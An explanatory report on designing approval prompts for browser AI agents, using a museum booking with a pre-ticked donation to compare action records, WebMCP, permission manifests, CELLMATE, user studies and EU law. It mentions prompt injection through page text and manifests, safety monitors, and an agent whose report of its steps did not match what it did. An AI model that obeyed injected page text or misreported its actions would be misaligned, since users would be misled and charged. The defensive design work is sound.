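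### How well the card has been tested

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, each a small web page on their own server. (They give the number as ten in one passage, but as 24 in the description of the method and the main results.) Eleven scenarios were legitimate tasks, such as submitting a contact form or making a $20 payment the user had authorised. The other 13 were attacks. Two language models ran the full set three times, and the rest ran only part of it.

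The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any check, so the card was not the main cause of their failures. The card interrupted the agents about once per legitimate task. No attacks succeeded with the card, compared with 68% to 100% of trials without any check, depending on the model. Another passage gives 80% as the lower figure, but the results for individual models include 68%.

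The researchers wrote a simple program to stand in for real users. It refused every action rated as an elevated risk and approved all the others. The results therefore show only whether the risk rules sorted these 24 pages correctly, not whether anyone would notice a wrong recipient on the card or still read it after a week of approving harmless forms. Irshad and colleagues list a study with real users as future work.

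The card never blocked a legitimate task, partly because the researchers built the legitimate pages so that a correct check would let them through. Each page either had no outside recipient or used a recipient or amount from the user's instruction. Even if the routine had recorded the museum's price correctly, the simulated user would have refused the £38.00 booking, because the request named no price. All 11 legitimate tasks also ended in a commitment, so the false warning on a simple search could not have appeared. The tests show that code can read a pending action from a live page and stop it, but they provide little evidence of how often the card would interrupt ordinary shopping.

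### Where reading the request stops

When a script builds the request, there may be no form to read. The browser can instead hold the request before sending it and build the record from its contents. But the prompt then appears after the click, when the page has already started to respond, and a page that times out within seconds may show an error while the user is thinking. Pages also send many requests in the background, for example to count visitors, so the browser would have to identify the one that matters.

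Reading the request may not be enough to understand it either. A field named `opt3` with the value 1 could stand for gift wrapping or a yearly subscription. If the field is a tick box, the text beside it may explain what it means, but a hidden field has no such text. For a form that sends only an order number, like the sofa order described earlier, an accurate record would contain the number and a statement that the browser can't tell what the order covers.

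A server can also do more than the request specifies. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid, after which the database automatically creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system holds the changes before they become final, compares them with what was approved, and cancels them if they include anything extra. This only works for someone who controls the database, and a browser agent's user doesn't control the museum's database.

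*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* instead proposes that the software first try the action without making it final, ask the user to approve the resulting effect, and check again just before carrying it out. The tests used four simulated services and 1,377 actions proposed by real models. When the approval covered only the call and its arguments, 7.8% of the proposals ended in an unsafe effect broader than the one approved, compared with none under the proposed method. Most websites don't offer agents a way to try an action like this. The closest equivalent is an order summary before the final button, which an agent can read like any other page.

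### Predicting the next page with a model

When the request is unreadable, another option is to have a language model predict what the action will do. Researchers call such a model a world model. In *DynaWeb* (2026), for example, the model receives the page's address, its accessibility tree, and the proposed action. It first describes the likely changes, then generates the next page's accessibility tree. Developers mainly use such predictions to help agents choose actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) describes systems that predict the results of several possible actions, rank the actions, and carry out the best one.

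Prediction can supply information that the museum's form lacks. A model that has learned from many ticket sites could make a good guess at whether "Continue" completes the sale and warn that tickets like these are often non-refundable.

The same reliance on typical pages is a weakness when the user needs to know about an unusual one. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) shows a predicted phone stopwatch screen that is missing the "Lap" button, because the model tends to simplify layouts. DynaWeb even instructs the model to shorten long pages by removing elements the agent is unlikely to need. When an agent is booking tickets, those elements could include a line about a newsletter that the user might need to see.

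Common ways of scoring predictions may not reveal such omissions. *WebWorld* (2026) checks whether a predicted page shows the main effect of the action. For the museum click, a predicted page that confirmed two tickets for 12 December would meet that standard even if it omitted the donation.

Results from agents are mixed. *WebSynthesis* (2025) notes that predicting before acting can help an agent avoid irreversible errors, but that the benefit depends heavily on how realistic the predictions are. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model to score possible actions in phone apps from the current screen alone, and another that also received a predicted next screen. The predictions changed the second model's ability to separate right actions from wrong ones by less than 0.001, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the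 predicted screens contained little useful information that wasn't already on the current screen. They might still help a person, because the result concerns choosing an action, not explaining it.

Others use predictions as a safety check. *SafePred* (2026) reports that predicting consequences helps catch risks that appear only some steps later, although smaller models without special training often mistake reasonable exploration for danger. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the idea with four models on digital office tasks. Blocking actions that were predicted to break the safety rules made all four models follow those rules better, but three completed less of their work. The check also used about six times as many tokens.

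Zhao and colleagues then examined the predictions separately. A model could be right about most actions and still miss many of the risky ones, because most actions are safe. Predictions were also less accurate for steps further ahead. In some tests the agents stayed safer even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come simply from making the agent reconsider. That would be enough for an automatic check, but a user who reads a prediction in a prompt needs it to be true.

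A predicted effect is also an account written by a model, so Weng's rule against relying on the agent's own description applies to it. A browser could still use a prediction to add a warning, such as "this will probably complete the purchase", if it marks the prediction as a guess. The prediction should not replace a value that the browser has read from the request or cancel a warning based on such a value. If the model predicts a plain ticket confirmation but the form contains `donation=5.00`, the user should still see the donation.

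## Websites that declare what their controls do

The museum's developers know what their "Continue" button does. If they published this in a form software can read, the browser would not have to work it out from field names or have a model predict it. Three designs would let them do so. Under WebMCP, a page offers agents named functions with descriptions. A permission manifest is a file in which a site lists what agents may do and when they must involve a person. CELLMATE relies on a list that gives names to the network requests a site accepts.

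### WebMCP: the page offers named tools

*WebMCP*, a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, lets a page register "tools", functions that an agent can call by name instead of clicking through the page. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and the code to run. The developer can also list the tool's inputs, give it a title, and add a hint that it only reads data. The description is meant for the agent and the title for the user, so the user may see only "Book tickets".

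A site can also turn an existing form into a tool by adding attributes to it. The museum might publish this, with the other fields left out:

```
<form toolname="book_tickets"
      tooldescription="Buys museum tickets for one date.">
  <input type="checkbox" name="donation" value="5.00" checked
         toolparamdescription="Adds a £5.00 donation.">
</form>
```

When an agent calls such a tool, the browser moves to the form and fills in its fields while the form stays visible to the user (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026, *宣告式 API*, the Chinese edition of Google's guide). Chrome draws a dashed outline around the form and its submit button, though the site can restyle both (Chrome for Developers, *Declarative API*, the English edition). If the museum also adds the `toolautosubmit` attribute, the agent can submit the form without a click from the user (Tiwari, 2026, *WebMCP in 2026*).

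Without that attribute, the user reads the museum's own page, including the two ticked boxes, and presses the button. This is much better than "click 47", but the boxes are no more noticeable than they would be to any other customer. The agent benefits more because it receives the donation as a named input with a description, so an agent told "nothing extra" has a clear reason to untick the box. But the group has not yet specified how the browser should fill in a form, so it is unclear whether a box that the agent doesn't mention would stay ticked.

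### The confirmation that the site writes

A tool written in JavaScript can buy the tickets without showing a form at all. For such cases the draft of April 2026 included a call, `requestUserInteraction`, that pauses the tool while the page asks the user something. Hora, in *Build a WebMCP confirmation flow with requestUserInteraction*, gives sample code in which the site composes the message, draws it on its own page and then continues or stops according to the answer. His example for a shop shows the number of items and the total. If the museum's developers copied it, the user might read:

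> Place order for 2 items totaling £43.00?

This message is true, but it leaves out the donation. The developers could instead list the tickets, donation and newsletter separately, but the draft doesn't require them to.

The message also appears where the agent can reach it, which Weng's conditions forbid. Hora's custom box is made of ordinary page elements that a browser agent could press. He also warns that users may not see the box if the tab is in the background. At a meeting in May, recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), one participant wanted a guarantee that the user would always see the request and worried that an abusive site could keep "hammering away" with prompts.

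The group is now redesigning the call. In *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput*, bwalderman (2026) proposed a version with three modes, and an editor agreed to remove the old interface from the draft in the meantime. According to W3C's minutes, the group decided on 11 June to specify the "interactive" mode first. In that mode the page still draws the prompt.

The hint that a tool only reads data could spare users some prompts. A browser can't tell whether a POST request is a search or a purchase, but if the site marks its search tool as read-only, an agent could run it without asking. A hint about reversibility would help users more, but it is hard to define. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but participants at the May meeting couldn't easily classify a calendar invitation that goes to other people. They agreed only to collect use cases.

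### Permission manifests: the site sets rules for agents

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose that each site publish a file called `agent-permissions.json` at a standard address. It contains rules about parts of the page, and each rule names a kind of action, the elements it covers, and whether agents may perform it. A rule can also limit how often agents act or require a person's confirmation. To make agents stop before they buy tickets, the museum would publish a rule such as:

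```
{ "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#tickets",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
```

The software that drives the browser can check this rule before every action and block a submission that nobody has confirmed. But the rule doesn't include the text of the confirmation prompt. The museum can require a pause, but the agent's developers still have to find out what the form will do and write the prompt, which might be anything from a full list of charges to "Allow this action?"

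The file can also hold guidelines in ordinary language, marked with words such as MUST or SHOULD. The museum could write that agents "MUST tell the user about any donation". Agents would pass this text to the language model, which might not follow it. Marro and colleagues warn that a hostile site could use guidelines to manipulate an agent, and they advise developers to treat the whole file as untrusted.

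Manifests are mainly meant to help site owners and agents cooperate. Many owners can't distinguish a helpful agent from a harmful one, so they block all automated visitors. Marro and colleagues argue that a manifest would let owners welcome agents that follow the rules and concentrate on blocking the rest. Their model is `robots.txt`, the file sites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Major search engines generally obey the file, but many programs that collect data in bulk ignore it. Marro and colleagues expect agents to split the same way over manifests. They built a library that reads manifests and a tool that generates them, but they argue for adoption without evidence from a trial with real sites.

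### CELLMATE: names for network requests

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, also work from the request instead of the click. In their design the site publishes an "agent sitemap", which matches each important request to a named action. An entry can also tell the browser where to find details such as the total, either in the request or on the page. The site's developers or a trusted third party then write policies, which are rules about when an agent may perform an action. For the museum, these might be:

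| Request | Named action | Available policy |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /tickets*` | ViewTickets | allow |
| `POST /order` | PlaceOrder | allow if the total is at most a chosen amount |
| `POST /order` | PlaceOrder | allow if the donation is at most a chosen amount |

Before the agent starts work, a language model selects which of these policies the task needs and fills in the amounts. A dialog then shows the user each policy's name, description and limits. The user can change them before agreeing. A browser extension then checks every request against the agreed policies, including any that a script sends without using a control on the page.

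The museum request would be rejected as written, because Meng and colleagues don't accept tasks that don't name a website. The user would have to add "at citymuseum.example". The model would then have to guess a spending limit, because the user gave no price. If it suggested £50, the booking would go through at £43.00 with the donation included. A donation limit of zero would stop that booking, but only if someone had written that policy and the model had matched "nothing extra" to it.

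This arrangement interrupts the user once instead of at every form, but the user has to judge the purchase before seeing the basket. In the researchers' tests, models chose and filled in policies with over 94% overall accuracy, and the checks made agents take 7.25% to 15% longer. These figures don't show whether people understand the dialog or would notice a limit that was too high.

### Status and browser support

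WebMCP comes from a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that develops many web standards. The draft is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. Chrome for Developers (2026) still describes it as a proposal "subject to change" in a guide updated on 7 October. Starting with Chrome 149, sites can use it in an origin trial, which lets them enable an unfinished feature for real visitors. Tiwari reports that the trial runs through Chrome 156 and that Microsoft Edge offers the feature through an experimental setting.

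Other browser makers are less keen. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), a review record from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, lists WebKit, the engine behind Safari, as opposed and Mozilla as interested but waiting. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* rates the feature as very unlikely to reach all the main browsers in its current form. According to W3C's minutes of a 20 August meeting, the architecture group had not yet delivered its verdict and the security analysis was still a draft.

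Few agents could use WebMCP tools. Tiwari wrote in late August that no mainstream agent, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, called them, and that hardly any sites offered them. He writes for a company that promotes testing tools for a server-based alternative, so he has some reason to play WebMCP down. But in its own guide, Google also refers developers to demonstration extensions that imitate an agent. CELLMATE and permission manifests are at an earlier stage. They have research prototypes, but no browser maker has announced support for them.

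### The case for declaring, and WebKit's alternative

Google argues that declared tools make agents more reliable, because an agent that works through buttons and fields can misread any of them, whereas a declared tool comes with a description of its purpose. Chrome for Developers adds that tools run visibly on the page, which helps users trust that the task is going as expected, and that the site keeps its own design. During the architecture group's August discussion, Sarah Drasner of Google said that agents already scrape pages, so declared tools should be compared with scraping. She also wanted website makers to have a voice in how agents use their sites. Lola Odelola, who chaired the meeting, replied that users' interests come before those of site authors.

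The WebKit team argues that if agents struggle with a site, its developers should instead fix the HTML and ARIA, the attributes that describe controls to screen readers, which would also benefit disabled users (quoted in Grigsby, 2026, *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*). *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, on hidde.blog, quotes a further objection: agents would still choose tools by reading ordinary-language descriptions, and the specification acknowledges that there is "no guarantee" that a tool does what it declares.

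Another advantage of WebKit's approach for approval prompts is that people who use the site directly also encounter its labels, so there is a fair chance that someone will complain about a misleading one. A description that only agents read could stay wrong for years. But the approach depends on developers writing the labels, and many still publish buttons without any text. Matthew Atkinson, a member of the architecture group, pointed out that some developers already fill ARIA attributes with text intended for agents, which doesn't help the people who depend on those attributes.

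Websites would probably adopt any of these designs unevenly. A large shop might see agents as a source of sales and pay developers to maintain its tools. Marro and colleagues expect less interest from sites that depend on advertising, since an agent's visit earns them little. A small museum may have nobody to maintain the tools.

Declarations also go out of date. In Meng and colleagues' example for Amazon, the sitemap reads the order total from the fourth row of a table. If Amazon inserted a discount row above it, the same entry would return a different figure. They recommend attaching a permanent identifier to the total, which works as long as developers keep it when they redesign the page. WebMCP's form tools are less prone to this because the browser takes the list of inputs from the form itself, but developers still have to update the tool's description themselves.

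### When the site profits from the answer

Meng and colleagues trust developers to write honest sitemaps because developers want to protect their users. That is reasonable for the threat they consider, an outsider who hides instructions in a product review or comment, because the site and its customer both want to stop that person. In the donation example, however, the museum writes the description and gains £5.00 if the customer overlooks the box. CELLMATE's security analysis does not cover malicious policies.

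The museum wouldn't need to lie. It could describe its tool as "Buys museum tickets", leave the donation out of its confirmation message, and publish no policy that limits donations. A permission manifest would even let it publish this rule:

```
{ "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#donation", "allowed": false }
```

An agent that obeyed the manifest could not untick the box, so it would have to ask the user to do it or abandon the booking.

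CELLMATE offers a partial remedy because people other than the site's operator can write the policies. Meng and colleagues suggest company administrators or volunteers like those who maintain EasyList, a shared list of ad-blocking rules. A consumer group could publish a policy that refuses unrequested donations on any ticket site with a usable sitemap. But outsiders would need to keep up with each site's changes, and Meng and colleagues built their 51-entry sitemap for GitLab, a service for software developers, by hand.

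### Sites that declare nothing

Most websites will have no declaration, and the agent should not treat its absence as a sign of safety. When a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, CELLMATE falls back to the status quo, so the user loses its protection where the site's information is inadequate. A browser can still build an action record from the pending form when the website has published nothing.

The browser should build the same record on sites that declare their actions. A declaration can explain an otherwise unreadable field, such as `opt3`, and the prompt can show that explanation as the site's own claim. Like a model's prediction, the declaration should not remove anything from the record. If a tool marked as read-only is about to send a payment, the browser should ignore the hint and ask the user.

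## Writing an approval prompt a non-expert can judge

Even an accurate action record has to be rewritten so that a person can read it in a few seconds. The obvious approach is to replace "click 47" with a plain sentence describing the click. IBM researchers built a tool that did this long before language models could operate a browser.

*CoScripter* (Leshed, Haber and colleagues, 2008) describes a Firefox add-on that recorded what a person did on a website and wrote each step as text, such as "click the Search button". The add-on could later run those same lines, all at once or one at a time, and it paused at any line containing the word "you" so that the person could do that step.

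The steps were easy enough to follow that one manager of support staff pasted them into emails as instructions for colleagues who didn't use the tool. Mistakes were also easy to spot. *The social scripting continuum* (Udell, 2007) quotes a script for updating a Facebook status in which one step originally clicked "Password" instead of "Login", a bug that anyone who has signed in to a website could find.

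But a readable step doesn't guarantee that the browser will do what the reader expects. CoScripter interpreted its lines loosely. When one user's script reached "click the Health link" on a page with no such link, it clicked another link at random. A list of steps also leaves out anything that nobody did. In CoScripter's style, the museum booking might look like this:

> go to citymuseum.example
>
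> select "12 December"
>
> enter "2" into "Tickets"
>
> click the "Continue" button

Every line is correct, but the donation is missing, so the prompt has to describe both the click and what it will do.

### What phone users made of permission screens

Describing effects in ordinary words isn't enough either, as early Android phones showed. Before the user installed an app, the phone listed what it would be able to do. Each entry had a large heading for the general category and a smaller label for the specific permission, and tapping it showed more details.

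In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions. The survey included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Just over half of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea of what a permission allowed but misjudged its extent.

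One permission let an app make phone calls. Its heading was "Services that cost you money" and its label was "Directly call phone numbers". When asked what it allowed, 35% of respondents chose placing phone calls and 32% wrongly chose charging purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that people relied on the heading because it was much larger than the label. An agent's prompt with "Payment" in large type and the details in small type would risk the same mistake.

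The layout can also make people think a screen isn't worth reading. Two participants in the laboratory study knew they accepted something before installing an app, but assumed it was a page of legal terms and had never read it.

These figures don't predict how well people will judge an agent's actions. The Android screen listed everything an app might do, and users had to imagine when the app would do each thing. A browser agent's prompt is about one action, and the browser often has the exact values involved. A single action should be easier to judge, if the prompt puts those values where people will look.

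### What to show, and in what order

For the museum booking, a prompt could contain the following, with the effect in the largest type:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | You asked: "Book two museum tickets for 12 December, nothing extra." |
| Effect | Send a booking for 2 tickets on 12 December. This may take payment at once. |
| Recipient | citymuseum.example receives the booking and a newsletter sign-up. |
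| Amount | £43.00, according to the museum's page: £38.00 for tickets and a £5.00 donation |
| Not asked for | £5.00 donation and newsletter sign-up. The site had already ticked both boxes. |
| Undo | The browser found no refund terms. Assume that you can't get the money back. |

The request comes first because the user has to compare everything else with it. Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting it word for word, so that people don't have to rely on memory. Someone who typed the museum request ten minutes ago may remember the tickets and the date but forget "nothing extra", which rules out the donation.

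Quoting the user's request works best when the request is short. If the user spent half an hour planning a holiday with the agent, the relevant instruction may be one sentence in the middle, and the model may quote the wrong one. The prompt should then let the user open the whole conversation. If the request was "same as last time", even an accurate quotation is useless unless the browser also shows what the user bought last time.

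The effect line should be no more definite than the evidence. "Send a booking" is certain, but immediate payment is only likely and the browser can't confirm it in advance, so the line uses "may take payment at once". "Submit the form" would be equally true, but a non-expert would learn very little from it.

The safest way to identify the recipient is by the site's address, since the browser uses it to send the request. A name such as "City Museum" is friendlier, but any site can put that name on its pages. If another company, such as a ticket insurer, also receives something, the prompt needs a separate line saying what that company will get.

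The line listing what the user didn't ask for is the most useful part of the museum prompt and the hardest to keep short. A reasonable rule is to list only the preset values that cost money, disclose personal data, contact someone or commit the user to future payments. The rest can go behind a link to everything the form will send. If the browser can't interpret some values, the prompt should state how many, as in "2 values the browser couldn't interpret". The prompt shouldn't include "Nothing else will happen", because the browser can't guarantee that.

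The prompt should always include a line showing whether the user can undo the action (yes, no or unknown). If designers leave the line out when the answer is unknown, a user could easily assume there is no problem. When the answer is yes, the prompt should give the conditions, for example "free cancellation until 10 December, according to the hotel's page".

A simple choice between allowing and refusing doesn't suit this booking. The prompt could offer "Book without the extras, £38.00" alongside "Refuse" and "Allow everything, £43.00". If the user chooses the £38.00 booking, the agent unticks both boxes and code rebuilds the action record. If the new record contains only two tickets for 12 December at £38.00, it matches what the user approved and the agent can go ahead. If anything else has changed, the browser asks again.

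The argument for this order is based on how a person would reason through the decision. Hossain and colleagues tested complete prompts, so their results don't show whether changing the order, such as by moving the amount above the recipient, would make a difference.

### Fixed sentences or model-written ones

A browser can produce this text from templates, which are fixed sentences with gaps for the values, such as "Send [amount] to [recipient]". It can also have a language model write the text. The two methods fail in different ways. Here are three possible descriptions of the museum click:

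| Method | Text |
|---|---|
| Template | Send a form to citymuseum.example. Total: £43.00. Donation: £5.00. Newsletter: yes. |
| Model, good result | This books your two tickets but also adds a £5.00 donation and a newsletter sign-up, although you asked for nothing extra. |
| Model, poor result | This completes your booking for two tickets on 12 December, for £43.00. |

The template text is stiff, and the user has to notice the conflict with "nothing extra". But the same record always produces the same sentence, so designers can test the wording once and translators can check it once. A person who has bought tickets before will also find the amount in the same place each time. A developer can write templates for paying, booking, sending, publishing, deleting and a few dozen other acts, but for anything else the browser has to fall back on "Send a form to this site", which is only a little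 better than "click 47". Because templates look alike, people may also stop reading them, a form of habituation.

A model can handle cases that no developer anticipated. It can work out that `betrag` on a German site means an amount and recognise that a donation conflicts with "nothing extra". The good result in the table is easier to judge than the template because the model has already made the comparison.

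The poor result is risky because it leaves out the donation, even though nothing in it is false. It would pass a program that checks whether every number and name in the model's sentence also appears in the action record. That check would catch a mistaken price, such as £34.00, but not the missing donation. A dishonest site could also put text on the page telling the model to describe the purchase as free of extras.

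*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a separate model to review each action an agent proposes and decide whether to run it, ask a person or refuse. When the model decides to ask, it also writes the question, under instructions not to repeat or change the action's name or arguments. A product that showed only this question could therefore leave the user without the exact values.

It is sensible to have templates present everything that code has read from the request, and a model add a line about what those facts mean for this user. As with a predicted effect, the prompt should mark that line as the model's own, and the line should not replace any of the template text. The extra line makes the prompt take longer to read and may repeat what the template already says.

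### Keeping the agent's reason apart from the facts

The agent can usually give a reason for an action, and sometimes the user needs that reason to judge it. For example, an agent booking a train might ask to open the user's email. The request looks alarming on its own, but "the rail company has sent a sign-in code" explains it.

An approval prompt can mislead users when it mixes the agent's reason for an action with the facts about it. "Submit the form to finish booking your two tickets" sounds like a description of the form, but "to finish booking your two tickets" is only what the agent intends. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking all their evidence from a recorder that logs what the agent did, rather than from the agent's own account.

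A reason can also discourage people from checking. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led people to rely too much on an AI's advice unless the explanations also made the advice easier to check. A fluent reason at the top of the prompt gives the user grounds to approve before reading the amount.

The reason therefore belongs below the facts, under a heading such as "The agent's explanation". Separating the two can also help the user spot a mistake. If the facts show a £43.00 booking and the explanation reads "to see the next page", the user can tell that the agent has misunderstood what the button does. The user would probably miss that contradiction if the prompt combined the facts and the explanation in one sentence.

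### Four prompts for the same purchase

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts, each giving people more help than the last. Two of them were the short description and the exact values compared earlier. In one office task, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds the attachment from the raw invoice rows. The recipient and file name look fine, so people can spot the problem only by connecting the attachment with an earlier step.

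Applied to the museum booking, the simplest of the four prompts would give a short description:

> The agent wants to submit a booking form.

The next adds the exact values that the agent is about to send:

> The agent wants to submit a booking form to citymuseum.example.
>
> date: 2026-12-12; total: 43.00; donation: 5.00; newsletter: 1; qty: 2

The third adds the user's request and a full log in order of time:

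> Your request: "Book two museum tickets for 12 December, nothing extra."
>
> 1. The agent opened the ticket page, which lists tickets at £19.00 each.
> 2. The agent opened the booking form. The site had already ticked "Add a £5.00 donation" and "Send me the newsletter".
> 3. The agent selected 12 December.
> 4. The agent entered 2 tickets.
> 5. The site showed a total of £43.00, including the donation.
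>
> Waiting for approval: submit the form to citymuseum.example with date: 2026-12-12; total: 43.00; donation: 5.00; newsletter: 1; qty: 2

The last, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps all of this but highlights the relevant events, here numbers 2 and 5. It also adds a statement of the consequence just above the buttons:

> The site had ticked the donation and newsletter boxes before the agent filled in the form. Submitting the form would send both choices to citymuseum.example. The £43.00 total includes the donation.

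The statement doesn't include a verdict that the donation breaks the user's instruction. Hossain and colleagues left out such verdicts so that the log and the stated consequence would contain the same facts and differ only in how they were organised. Their results don't show whether a line headed "Not asked for" would help further.

### What the study found

The 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt, were unpaid and came from social media communities. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused 12 actions, making 960 decisions in all. Half of the actions were harmless and half broke the user's instructions.

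The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of actions people approved when they should have refused. A prompt could lower this rate by frightening people into refusing everything, so Hossain and colleagues also measured the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless actions people approved.

| Prompt | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median decision time |
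|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, and a further 8.3 points lower with the stated consequence.

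That further difference is uncertain. After adjusting for the type of task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the stated consequence led to 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. Since the interval includes zero, organising the same facts around the consequence may have had no effect on unsafe approvals. The intervals for comprehension and legitimate approvals also include zero. The time saving is better supported, at 5.4 seconds with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

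Participants rated both of the longer prompts as much more demanding than the short description, and the median decision took about twice as long with the stated consequence. Out of 120 unsafe and 120 harmless actions, the group with the stated consequence approved 37 fewer unsafe ones than the group with the short description, but also 7 fewer harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how often an agent proposes something harmful, which is surely less than half the time in ordinary use.

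The results also varied with the kind of evidence that revealed the problem. When the exact values were enough to reveal it, people approved 10 of 40 unsafe actions with the log and 7 of 40 with the stated consequence. The museum donation is an example, since `donation=5.00` is in the form. When the problem depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain those steps, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better. Both groups of decisions are too small to be conclusive.

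All the consequence statements that participants saw were correct. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the software that would have to find consequences in practice, using 120 actions that broke the user's instructions. It detected 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge 6. If the software misses a problem, the prompt could show a reassuring statement, and people who have learned to trust these statements might not check the values above them. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up study that shows people deliberately wrong statements to see whether they notice.

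In these email, document and purchasing tasks, the agents used named tools with labelled inputs, such as a file and a recipient, rather than raw clicks on web pages, so the exact values were already fairly easy to read. A browser agent has to recover its values from forms with fields like `opt3`. The study gives designers good reason to show the user's request and the exact facts, but the improvement could be smaller on websites where the browser can't read those facts properly.

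### What EU law requires a buyer to see

EU law sets the minimum information that the bank's and the shop's screens must show in an online purchase. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 covers the bank's screen. It applies when a bank or other payment provider checks a payer's identity with at least two separate proofs, such as a password and a phone. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and it ties the payment code to both.

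For the museum booking, the bank would correctly show £43.00 and the museum's name, but the user would still not know about the donation. The rule protects people from paying the wrong sum or the wrong party, but it doesn't cover what makes up the sum, which a browser agent's prompt also has to show.

The shop's rule comes from the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011. Just before a consumer places an order, the shop must clearly show the main features of what they are buying, the total price and, for a subscription, how long it lasts. The shop must also label the order button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise, the order doesn't bind the consumer. If the museum sold tickets in the EU and its "Continue" button completed the purchase, that label would not be enough. The directive also entitles consumers to a refund of extra payments that a shop obtained through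 a pre-ticked box.

These duties fall on the shop and depend on a person reading the button. If an agent reads it instead, the shop can comply fully without the buyer ever seeing the button. The agent's developer could still apply the same idea by labelling the approval button "Book and pay £43.00" instead of "Allow".

Both sets of rules may change. The European Parliament's *Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026) contains a provisional agreement on new payment rules. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports on a proposed directive that would amend the Consumer Rights Directive.

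The clearest official position on agents is in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 11 November. According to the law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 would require companies that offer purchasing agents to ask consumers, on first use, whether they want to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set (such as a maximum price), or none. Before asking for confirmation, an agent would have to present key information about the contract. According to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a report on a Czech technology site, this includes the price and the seller's identity.

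The proposal would also require the agent to disclose if its provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, which none of the four tested prompts did. The agent would then have to ask for confirmation even if the consumer had chosen to confirm nothing. A prompt might need a line such as "The maker of this agent is paid to suggest this shop". CIOtrends reports that lawyers are unsure whether a commission paid only after a completed sale would trigger this requirement.

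The Commission also wants to ban default options that consumers have to reject, including pre-ticked boxes and items a shop adds to the basket, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A ban would leave agents with fewer unwanted extras to report, but they would still find some on sites that ignored the ban or weren't covered by it.

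None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and William Fry notes that the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not govern an agent that arranges a loan or an insurance policy. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks EU and national authorities may yet issue guidance on payments made by agents.

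## Choosing which actions to stop for

A clear approval prompt helps only if it appears before the museum charges the user, and only if the user is still reading prompts by then. Both conditions depend on when and how often the agent asks for approval.

The museum booking takes five actions. The agent opens the ticket page, opens the booking form, selects 12 December, enters 2 tickets and clicks "Continue". Suppose this last click completes the purchase. The agent's developers could choose any of these rules:

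| When the agent asks | Prompts | What the user can do about the donation |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 5 | Remove it at the fifth prompt |
| Before committing actions only | 1 | Remove it |
| After every three actions and at the end | 2 | Remove it at the first check, if they notice the ticked box |
| Once, for a plan | 1 | Rule out donations in general, without knowing that this form adds one |
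| At the end | 1 | Ask the museum for a refund |

Three of these rules interrupt the user once, but only the prompt before the committing action shows the donation while the user can still remove it. If the user chooses to book without the extras, the agent has to untick two boxes and click "Continue" again. With these three extra actions, an agent that asks before every action would show eight prompts in total. An agent that asks only before committing actions could still show just one, because the browser can check that the corrected booking matches what the user chose.

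### Asking often or rarely

The best argument for asking the user before every action is that nobody has to predict which actions matter. Code that looks for structural signs of a committing action can miss one, and some forms save as the agent types. Frequent checks also let the user catch mistakes before the agent builds on them.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the agent's list of steps included a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. Six said they could take over from an agent but didn't know when to look, so they had to keep watching.

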